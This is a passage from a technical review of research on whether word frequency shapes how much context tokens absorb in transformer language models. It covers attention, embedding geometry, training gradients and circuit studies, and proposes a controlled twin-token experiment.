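Maiorca and colleagues also tried to predict the consensus from the text alone, using 550 documents of English prose. They gave a regression model five groups of word properties: position, surface form (such as length and capital letters), frequency, predictability, and grammatical role. With all five groups, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the consensus, compared with 0.88 for a single language model.

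On its own, grammatical role predicted the consensus best, followed by surface form, predictability and frequency. Position predicted nothing, as expected after correcting for it. When the researchers left out one group at a time, the prediction worsened most without grammatical role or predictability, and only a little without frequency.

This counts against the idea that frequency is a major reason why tokens receive attention. It is much weaker evidence about what they send, because the team used attention weights without vector lengths in this analysis. In BERT-base, word frequency was much more closely related to vector length than to attention weight. If current models are similar, an analysis of weights alone would miss most of the effect of frequency. Running the same regression on the full marginal attention would settle this.

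Frequency also overlaps with the other properties. Prepositions, for example, are usually common words, so a regression that includes part of speech already captures some of the same information. Removing frequency therefore reduces the fit only slightly, even if frequency matters. The paper doesn't report whether frequent words rank higher or lower in the consensus, so its results can't confirm that rare words send more.

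### Frequent words hold on to their meanings

One translation experiment seems at first to suggest that frequent words do not take in more context. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin words new meanings and tested whether language models used them. For example, they might define the word for "programmer" as "apple" in the prompt, then have the model translate a sentence containing that word into English. Some sentences fit the familiar meaning, such as one about choosing a career, while others fit the new meaning, such as one about ripe fruit.

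The experiment used 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, divided into three frequency bands. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5.5, plus a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-LLM and Gemma 3 families. The table shows how often the models used only the new meaning, averaged over all nine.

| Condition | Frequent words | Medium | Rare words |
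| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New meaning from another category | 70.92% | 75.33% | 78.97% |
| New meaning from the same category | 76.13% | 79.47% | 83.14% |
| Another category, with "may mean" instead of "means" | 52.97% | 57.22% | 61.84% |

The gap between frequent and rare words is 7 to 9 percentage points in each case. In the first condition, the odds that a model used the new meaning were 2.12 times as high for rare words as for frequent ones, after allowing for differences between models, prompts, sentences and individual words.

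Models might adopt a new meaning for a rare word because they don't know the old one. To check this, Wu and colleagues kept only the cases in which the same model had used the familiar meaning when the prompt gave no definition. The odds of adopting the new meaning were still 1.98 times as high for rare words. However, which meaning fit the sentence mattered more than frequency. Models used the new meaning 85.86% of the time when it fit the sentence and 64.29% of the time when the old one did.

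When the context gives a word a new meaning, the translation depends on whether that meaning is stronger than the one the model learned in training. The researchers suggest that the learned association is stronger for frequent words. A frequent word could therefore absorb more context than a rare word and still keep its learned meaning. Suppose the context supports a frequent word's new meaning with a strength of 3, and its learned meaning has a strength of 4. For a rare word, the strengths are 2 and 1. Only the rare word changes its meaning, although the frequent word has taken in more from its context.

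The two experiments also compare different words. The translation experiment uses only nouns, so we can't learn from it how function words behave. Its most frequent word, the one for "reporter", occurs about 370 times per million in the Chinese corpus, while the English prepositions in the absorption study average 1,756 per million in that study's corpus. The translation experiment's frequency bands are also relative to each category, so "electrician" counts as rare at about 3 occurrences per million, while "bass drum" counts as frequent at about 2.

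A model can use a new meaning even when the source word can't take it in. In one version of the prompt, the definition came only after the sentence to translate. Words in a left-to-right model can't draw on later text, so neither the source word in that sentence nor its copy in the definition could take in the new meaning, which came after both. Wu and colleagues scored these translations with COMET, a program that rates how well a translation matches a reference. When the definition was a plain dictionary entry, the average score was 0.847 against a reference with the new meaning and 0.740 against one with the familiar meaning. Scores were also higher against the new-meaning reference with the other four wordings of the prompt. The models must have combined the word and its definition at later positions, such as those where they produced the translation.

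## Is word frequency itself the cause?

Nobody has yet shown that word frequency itself is the cause. Frequent words differ from rare ones in grammar, predictability, position and the number of tokens they are split into, and any of these could explain why frequent words draw more on other tokens. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests whether language models still recognise grammatical sentences when the words are rare, notes that rare words also appear in fewer and less typical contexts. Some measurement methods also score frequent and rare words differently for reasons unrelated to context.

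### Function words and content words

If the difference comes from grammar, frequency should not matter among words of the same type. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial test, because its first experiment uses only nouns and verbs. The experiment used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". For each pair, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the word's two representations in BERT-base, averaged over the last four layers.

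The more often a word occurred in BERT's training data, the less similar its representations in two sentences were. Frequency accounted for 13% of the variation in similarity when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and 14% when it had different meanings. The relation persisted after controlling for the word's number of dictionary senses, its part of speech, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. Nouns and verbs did not differ.

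So the contrast between function and content words can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for much of the gap between "the" and "sonata", since the experiment included no function words. The sentences also differed from word to word, and frequent verbs may occur in more varied sentences.

### Predictability

Common words are usually easier to predict than rare ones. If predictability is the cause, the same word should draw on different amounts of context in different sentences, and frequency should make no difference among equally predictable words.

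A word's own predictability is probably not the cause. Cho and colleagues placed every word in the same sentences, which often put a preposition where only a verb would fit. Common words were very surprising in such positions, yet they still generally drew more on other tokens than rare words did. In a left-to-right model, the predictability of the next word may matter more, but no one has compared common and rare words while holding that constant.

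Text that repeats itself offers a way to separate predictability from word frequency. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens that follow contexts seen fewer than about ten times in training. Models predict some of these tokens very well, and in 61% of those cases the model could have found the answer by looking for an earlier occurrence of the preceding token in the same text and copying what came next. The figure was 11.2% for other tokens. A rare word's second appearance in a text can therefore be easy to predict even though its training frequency is unchanged. Comparing first and second appearances would show how much predictability matters by itself, although the model can also draw on the first appearance when it reaches the second.

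### Position and word pieces

In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, frequent and rare words behaved differently even in the same position, so position can't explain that result. Position can still distort measurements on ordinary text.

Splitting words into pieces is harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers often average the representations of a word's pieces, which reduces variation. If two pieces vary equally and independently between sentences, their average varies only 71% as much as either piece. Rare words have more pieces, so they would seem to take in less context even if each piece took in as much as a common word does.

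Zhou and colleagues checked whether split words affected their experiment on nouns and verbs, and found nearly identical results when they used only the first piece of each split word. The safest approach is still to compare only words that are single tokens. Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, has 26,863 tokens that are whole words in plain Latin letters, enough to compare words over a wide range of frequencies.

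### Attention sinks

An attention sink receives a lot of attention but passes on little information. Suppose two words each place 10% of their attention on themselves, but the first places 30% on the sink and the second places 70%. That leaves 60% and 20% for the rest of the text, so the first word can take in about three times as much context. If rare words attend more to sinks, this could explain why they take in less context.

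There is little evidence on whether word frequency itself is the cause. In BERT-base, the relation between frequency and the mixing ratio still holds when the analysis leaves out the special tokens' own ratios. But ordinary words can still attend to those special tokens, so the analysis doesn't test whether rare words attend to them more.

Even if rare words do place more attention on the sink, that would explain only how they take in less context. Why they attend more to the sink could still depend on their frequency or on how much information they carry. A simple first step would be to measure how much attention frequent and rare words of the same type place on the sink.

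### How cosine similarity can create a difference

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied cosine similarity as a measure of meaning. They counted two uses of a word as having the same meaning if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the similarity threshold. In another dataset, where people had rated similarity from 1 to 10, frequent words again had lower cosine similarity than expected from their ratings.

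Cosine similarity could still measure context mixing accurately. "Carry" can mean the same thing in two sentences while its representations contain different information about who is carrying what. If frequent words take in more of this information, we would expect their representations to differ more than their meanings do.

There is a real problem, though, because cosine similarity also depends on what the representations have in common. The earlier formula for self-similarity combined a fixed part from the word itself with a context part. If these have lengths $a$ and $c$, and all words also share a part of length $m$ in a direction unrelated to both, the similarity between two occurrences becomes

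$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + a^2}{m^2 + a^2 + c^2}$$

With $a = c = 1$, the similarity is 0.50 when $m = 0$ and 0.83 when $m = 2$. The word takes in the same amount of context in both cases, but the higher score makes it seem to take in much less when $m = 2$. Zhou and colleagues suggest that frequent words have a smaller component along such a common direction, which could lower their similarity scores even if they take in no more context.

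Ethayarajh's correction subtracts one average for the whole layer, so it doesn't account for how similarity varies with word frequency. A better baseline would be the similarity between different words of the same frequency.

Zhou and colleagues also measured variation by distance instead of angle. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences from Wikipedia and found the smallest sphere that contained all ten representations. The correlation between the sphere's radius and the logarithm of word frequency was 0.62. For the words in their first experiment, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone 45%, and the two together 58%.

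This is weaker confirmation than it seems. If two vectors have the same length $L$, the squared distance between them is $2L^2(1 - \cos)$, so distance and cosine similarity give the same information. BERT's normalisation keeps vector lengths fairly similar, so the two measures overlap heavily. The sentences containing the ten occurrences also differed from word to word.

Larger spheres also affect comparisons between different words. A sphere of radius $r$ whose centre lies at distance $d$ from the origin spans an angle of $2\arcsin(r/d)$. For $d = 4$, that is 29 degrees when $r = 1$ and 60 degrees when $r = 2$. The representations of a frequent word therefore cover a wider range of directions, so fewer of them may be close to a given related word. Zhou and colleagues note that this argument doesn't explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself.

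*Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a later method that corrects cosine similarity by discounting a vector's length according to the word's frequency. This correction makes sense for matching human judgements of meaning, but using it to measure context mixing could remove the difference we want to explain.

A test that doesn't use cosine similarity is more informative. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) inserts each word into the same 30 sentences and uses a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's BERT representation alone. The classifier is trained on the representations of mask tokens in those positions, not on the test words. Its error rate was 4.5% for words that occur fewer than 1,000 times in BERT's training data and under 0.07% for words that occur more than 100,000 times, compared with about 97% for random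 guessing.

These results suggest that neither cosine similarity nor varied contexts account for the whole difference. However, even rare words' representations contain enough context to identify the sentence more than 95% of the time. The classifier might also do worse on rare words because their representations differ more from those of the mask token, rather than because they contain less context.

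### Rare tokens in the lower layers

Rare tokens do occupy an unusual place among the representations, especially in the lower layers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, studied the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a related model. At each layer, they fitted a normal distribution to the representations of tokens in 1,000 ordinary sentences. They then measured how far the tokens in 5,000 new sentences lay from the centre $\mu$:

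$$d = \sqrt{(y - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (y - \mu)}$$

Here $y$ is a token's representation and $\Sigma$ describes how much the representations vary in each direction, so a given difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. In the lower layers of all three models, frequent tokens lay near the centre and rare ones towards the edge. This relation weakened in higher layers, and in XLNet it eventually disappeared. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, plotted RoBERTa's representations at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the rarest 20% of tokens lay in a different region from the rest.

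Part of this is unavoidable, because a few frequent words make up most of any text, so the centre lies closer to them. But frequent and rare tokens still start from different places, so the same amount of added context could change their directions or distances by different amounts. Li, Zhu and colleagues do not establish why the effect fades. It may fade because tokens take in enough context for their starting vectors to matter less.

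### How little training rare tokens receive

Frequency could also have a direct effect through training. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the text, so a rare token's embedding gets fewer adjustments than a common token's. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this gap.

Suppose each training step uses $n$ tokens, and a token makes up a share $f$ of the text. The probability that it appears in a given step is

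$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n \leq f n$$

When the token is absent, its embedding's gradient is zero. (The gradient is the set of derivatives that determines the adjustment.) Let $G^2$ be the largest possible squared length of the gradient when a token appears, and $G_{\min}^2$ the smallest for a common token. Over many steps, the accumulated squared gradients of a rare and a common token then satisfy

$$\frac{\text{rare}}{\text{common}} \leq \frac{f_{\text{rare}}\, n\, G^2}{P_{\text{common}}\, G_{\min}^2}$$

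Jaiswal and colleagues applied this to two tokens, one that occurs once in 120 million tokens and one that occurs about a million times in the same 120 million. With 16,384 tokens per step, the rare token appears in about one step in 7,400, while the common token appears about 136 times per step. Assuming that $G^2$ is ten times $G_{\min}^2$, they conclude that the common token accumulates at least 100,000 times as much gradient. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the gap at six orders of magnitude rather than five.

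The inequality doesn't support either figure. The probability that the common token appears in a step is almost 1, so the inequality gives a minimum gap of about 730, or just under three orders of magnitude. The larger figure comes from replacing this probability with 136, the expected number of occurrences.

The true gap could still be that large. A common token's gradient in one step is the sum of the contributions from all its occurrences. If 136 contributions point in unrelated directions, their sum has a squared length about 136 times that of one contribution. With equal contributions, the gap would be about a million. But this calculation holds only for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam scale each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients, so the embeddings probably move by more similar amounts. Some models also use the same embeddings for input and output, so a token's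 vector is trained even when the token is absent.

In the team's measurements of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, rare tokens had shorter embeddings than common ones. As training continued, the embeddings of rare tokens kept shrinking while those of common tokens grew.

To compensate, the researchers gave each token several extra embeddings, which every layer could add to the token's representation. A learned switch controlled how much each layer used them. With eight extra embeddings per token, the prediction loss fell by 0.704 for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 for the most common tenth. In the last layer, the switch gave the extra embeddings 47% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 11% for the most common ones.

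These results show that rare tokens benefit from more direct information about token identity, but they don't measure context mixing. Before the change, the loss was about 7.8 for the rarest tenth of tokens and 2.8 for the most frequent tenth, which suggests that the researchers grouped tokens by the word the model had to predict. The extra embeddings, however, describe the token the model has just read. Better predictions of rare words therefore don't show that the model learned better embeddings for those words.

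Poor training also seems unlikely to explain why rare words take in less context. Suppose it leaves a rare token with a vector of length 1, while a common token has one of length 2. If both receive a context vector of length 0.5, the context's share is 33% for the rare token and 20% for the common one. A token with a poorly trained embedding should also influence others less, as in the thought experiment by Cho and colleagues. In most of the larger models, rare tokens instead take in less context and influence others more.

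### Why replacing rare tokens causes larger changes

In a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, Conti and colleagues replaced one token at a time with the token whose embedding was most similar, and measured how far the text's embeddings moved. The embeddings moved further when the replaced token was rare, which could mean that rare tokens influence other tokens more.

However, the researchers made this comparison at the embedding layer, before any token has drawn on another. The shift therefore measures only the distance between a token and its replacement, so it isn't evidence of how much the token influences others. Common words and numbers often have a close substitute, such as "three" for "two", but a rare token may have none, which fits with its position at the edge of the representations.

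Conti and colleagues followed some replacements through all 12 layers. In 500 reviews, the differences between the original and altered texts generally grew with depth, except in the last layer. But they selected the replacements that caused the smallest initial shifts, and these mostly involved punctuation and numbers. They also didn't compare rare and common tokens. To compare influence fairly, they would need to use replacements that cause equal initial shifts and leave out the replaced position when measuring the effect.

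### Do recent models route rare words differently?

In 2019, Voita, Talbot and colleagues found an attention head that tended to attend to the rarest words in a sentence. Two papers from 2025 looked for special processing of rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia and found it in the feed-forward neurons but not in attention.

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the output of each neuron in the last feed-forward block with its average value and recorded how the prediction loss changed on 25,088 tokens of web text. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large effect for rare tokens, but no such group appeared for common tokens.

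The researchers then asked whether particular attention heads send information to these neurons. In the last two layers, attention patterns for rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89. Attention was also about equally concentrated, scoring 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones on a scale where 0 means attention is spread evenly and values near 1 mean one token receives nearly all of it.

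Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, matched rare and common tokens by part of speech, length and position in the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, removing the most important head reduced the activity of the special neurons by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head and 45.3% for all the heads in a layer. The neurons therefore depend on attention, but not on any one head.

The papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they share an author and report identical figures for the correlation and concentration of attention, even though they define rare tokens differently. Equal concentration also doesn't mean that tokens take in equal amounts of context, since a token with 90% of its attention on itself has the same score as one with 90% on its neighbour. In a long text, a score of 0.34 means that no token can receive much more than a third of the attention, so rare tokens can't have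 placed most of theirs on an attention sink in these layers.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whole networks. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. All the words in a text came from one of four frequency bands. Each band contained 703 lowercase, single-token words, and the mix of word lengths was the same in every band.

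The researchers then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to perform the task. Their algorithm tests one connection at a time by replacing the values it carries with those from a text in which random words replace the repeated ones. The algorithm removes the connection if the output hardly changes. They used three sets of texts for each band, and for a control group that mixed the bands, and obtained 75 circuits.

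Circuits for rarer words tended to be larger and contained different connections, but they worked almost equally well for words of other frequencies. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also didn't disrupt the task. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

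To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small Transformers to follow either of two rules that used different components, and the tests told the rules apart. In the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but might miss a smaller one. The results of *FreqBLiMP* also suggest that models process rare and common words in much the same way. Rarer words made sentences much less probable, but only modestly reduced how often models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

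None of this contradicts the 2019 result, because the studies answer different questions.

| Study | Where it looked | What it tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rare-word head of 2019 | First layer of translation encoders | Which word in a sentence receives the most attention |
| Liu and colleagues; Liu | Last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia | Whether rare tokens rely on special heads to reach certain neurons |
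| Makou and colleagues | All layers of Pythia | Whether copying rare words needs different connections |

The copying task could not show whether a head draws more on rare words than on common ones, because all the words in a text were about equally rare. The studies of the last layers would also miss such a head if it were in the first layers. A direct test would use ordinary sentences, examine every layer, and check whether any head draws more on the rarer of two words of the same type.

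### Changing only a word's frequency

The best way to separate frequency from everything that accompanies it is to give the same word two different frequencies:

1. Choose a set of words, including both function words and content words, and give each one two separate tokens, A and B.
2. Each time a chosen word appears in the training text, use A with a probability of 99% and B with a probability of 1%.
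3. Train a new model on this text.
4. Place A and B in the same test sentences, and measure how much context each takes in and how strongly each influences other tokens.

A and B would have the same meaning, grammar, length and typical contexts, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from frequency. If A, the more frequent of the two, took in more context, frequency would be a cause. If A and B behaved alike while "the" still took in more than "sonata", grammar or meaning would be a better explanation. Repeating the experiment with longer training would show whether B just needs more examples to catch up.

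*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) applies this idea to older embeddings. It replaces a word such as "cat" or "the" with a set of invented words that share its contexts but differ in frequency. These older embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence, so the experiment can't measure context mixing.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) manipulates word frequency in BERT's training text. The researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then added some back so that each verb appeared a set number of times. They measured how often the model made subject–verb agreement errors, but not how much the verbs drew on other tokens.

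Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the closest design in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. They gave each of 16,000 tokens an identical twin, chose between the two at random with equal probability at each occurrence, and trained a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 on 1.2 billion tokens from books. The embeddings of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens. When only half of the vocabulary was duplicated, the model became noticeably worse at predicting rare tokens that had been split, and splitting affected these tokens most.

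So frequency affects what a model learns about a token, even when meaning and context stay the same. But the twins in each pair were equally frequent, and the researchers measured embeddings and predictions, not context mixing. An uneven coin would make one twin more frequent than the other, and comparing how much each draws on other tokens would then test whether frequency itself affects context mixing.
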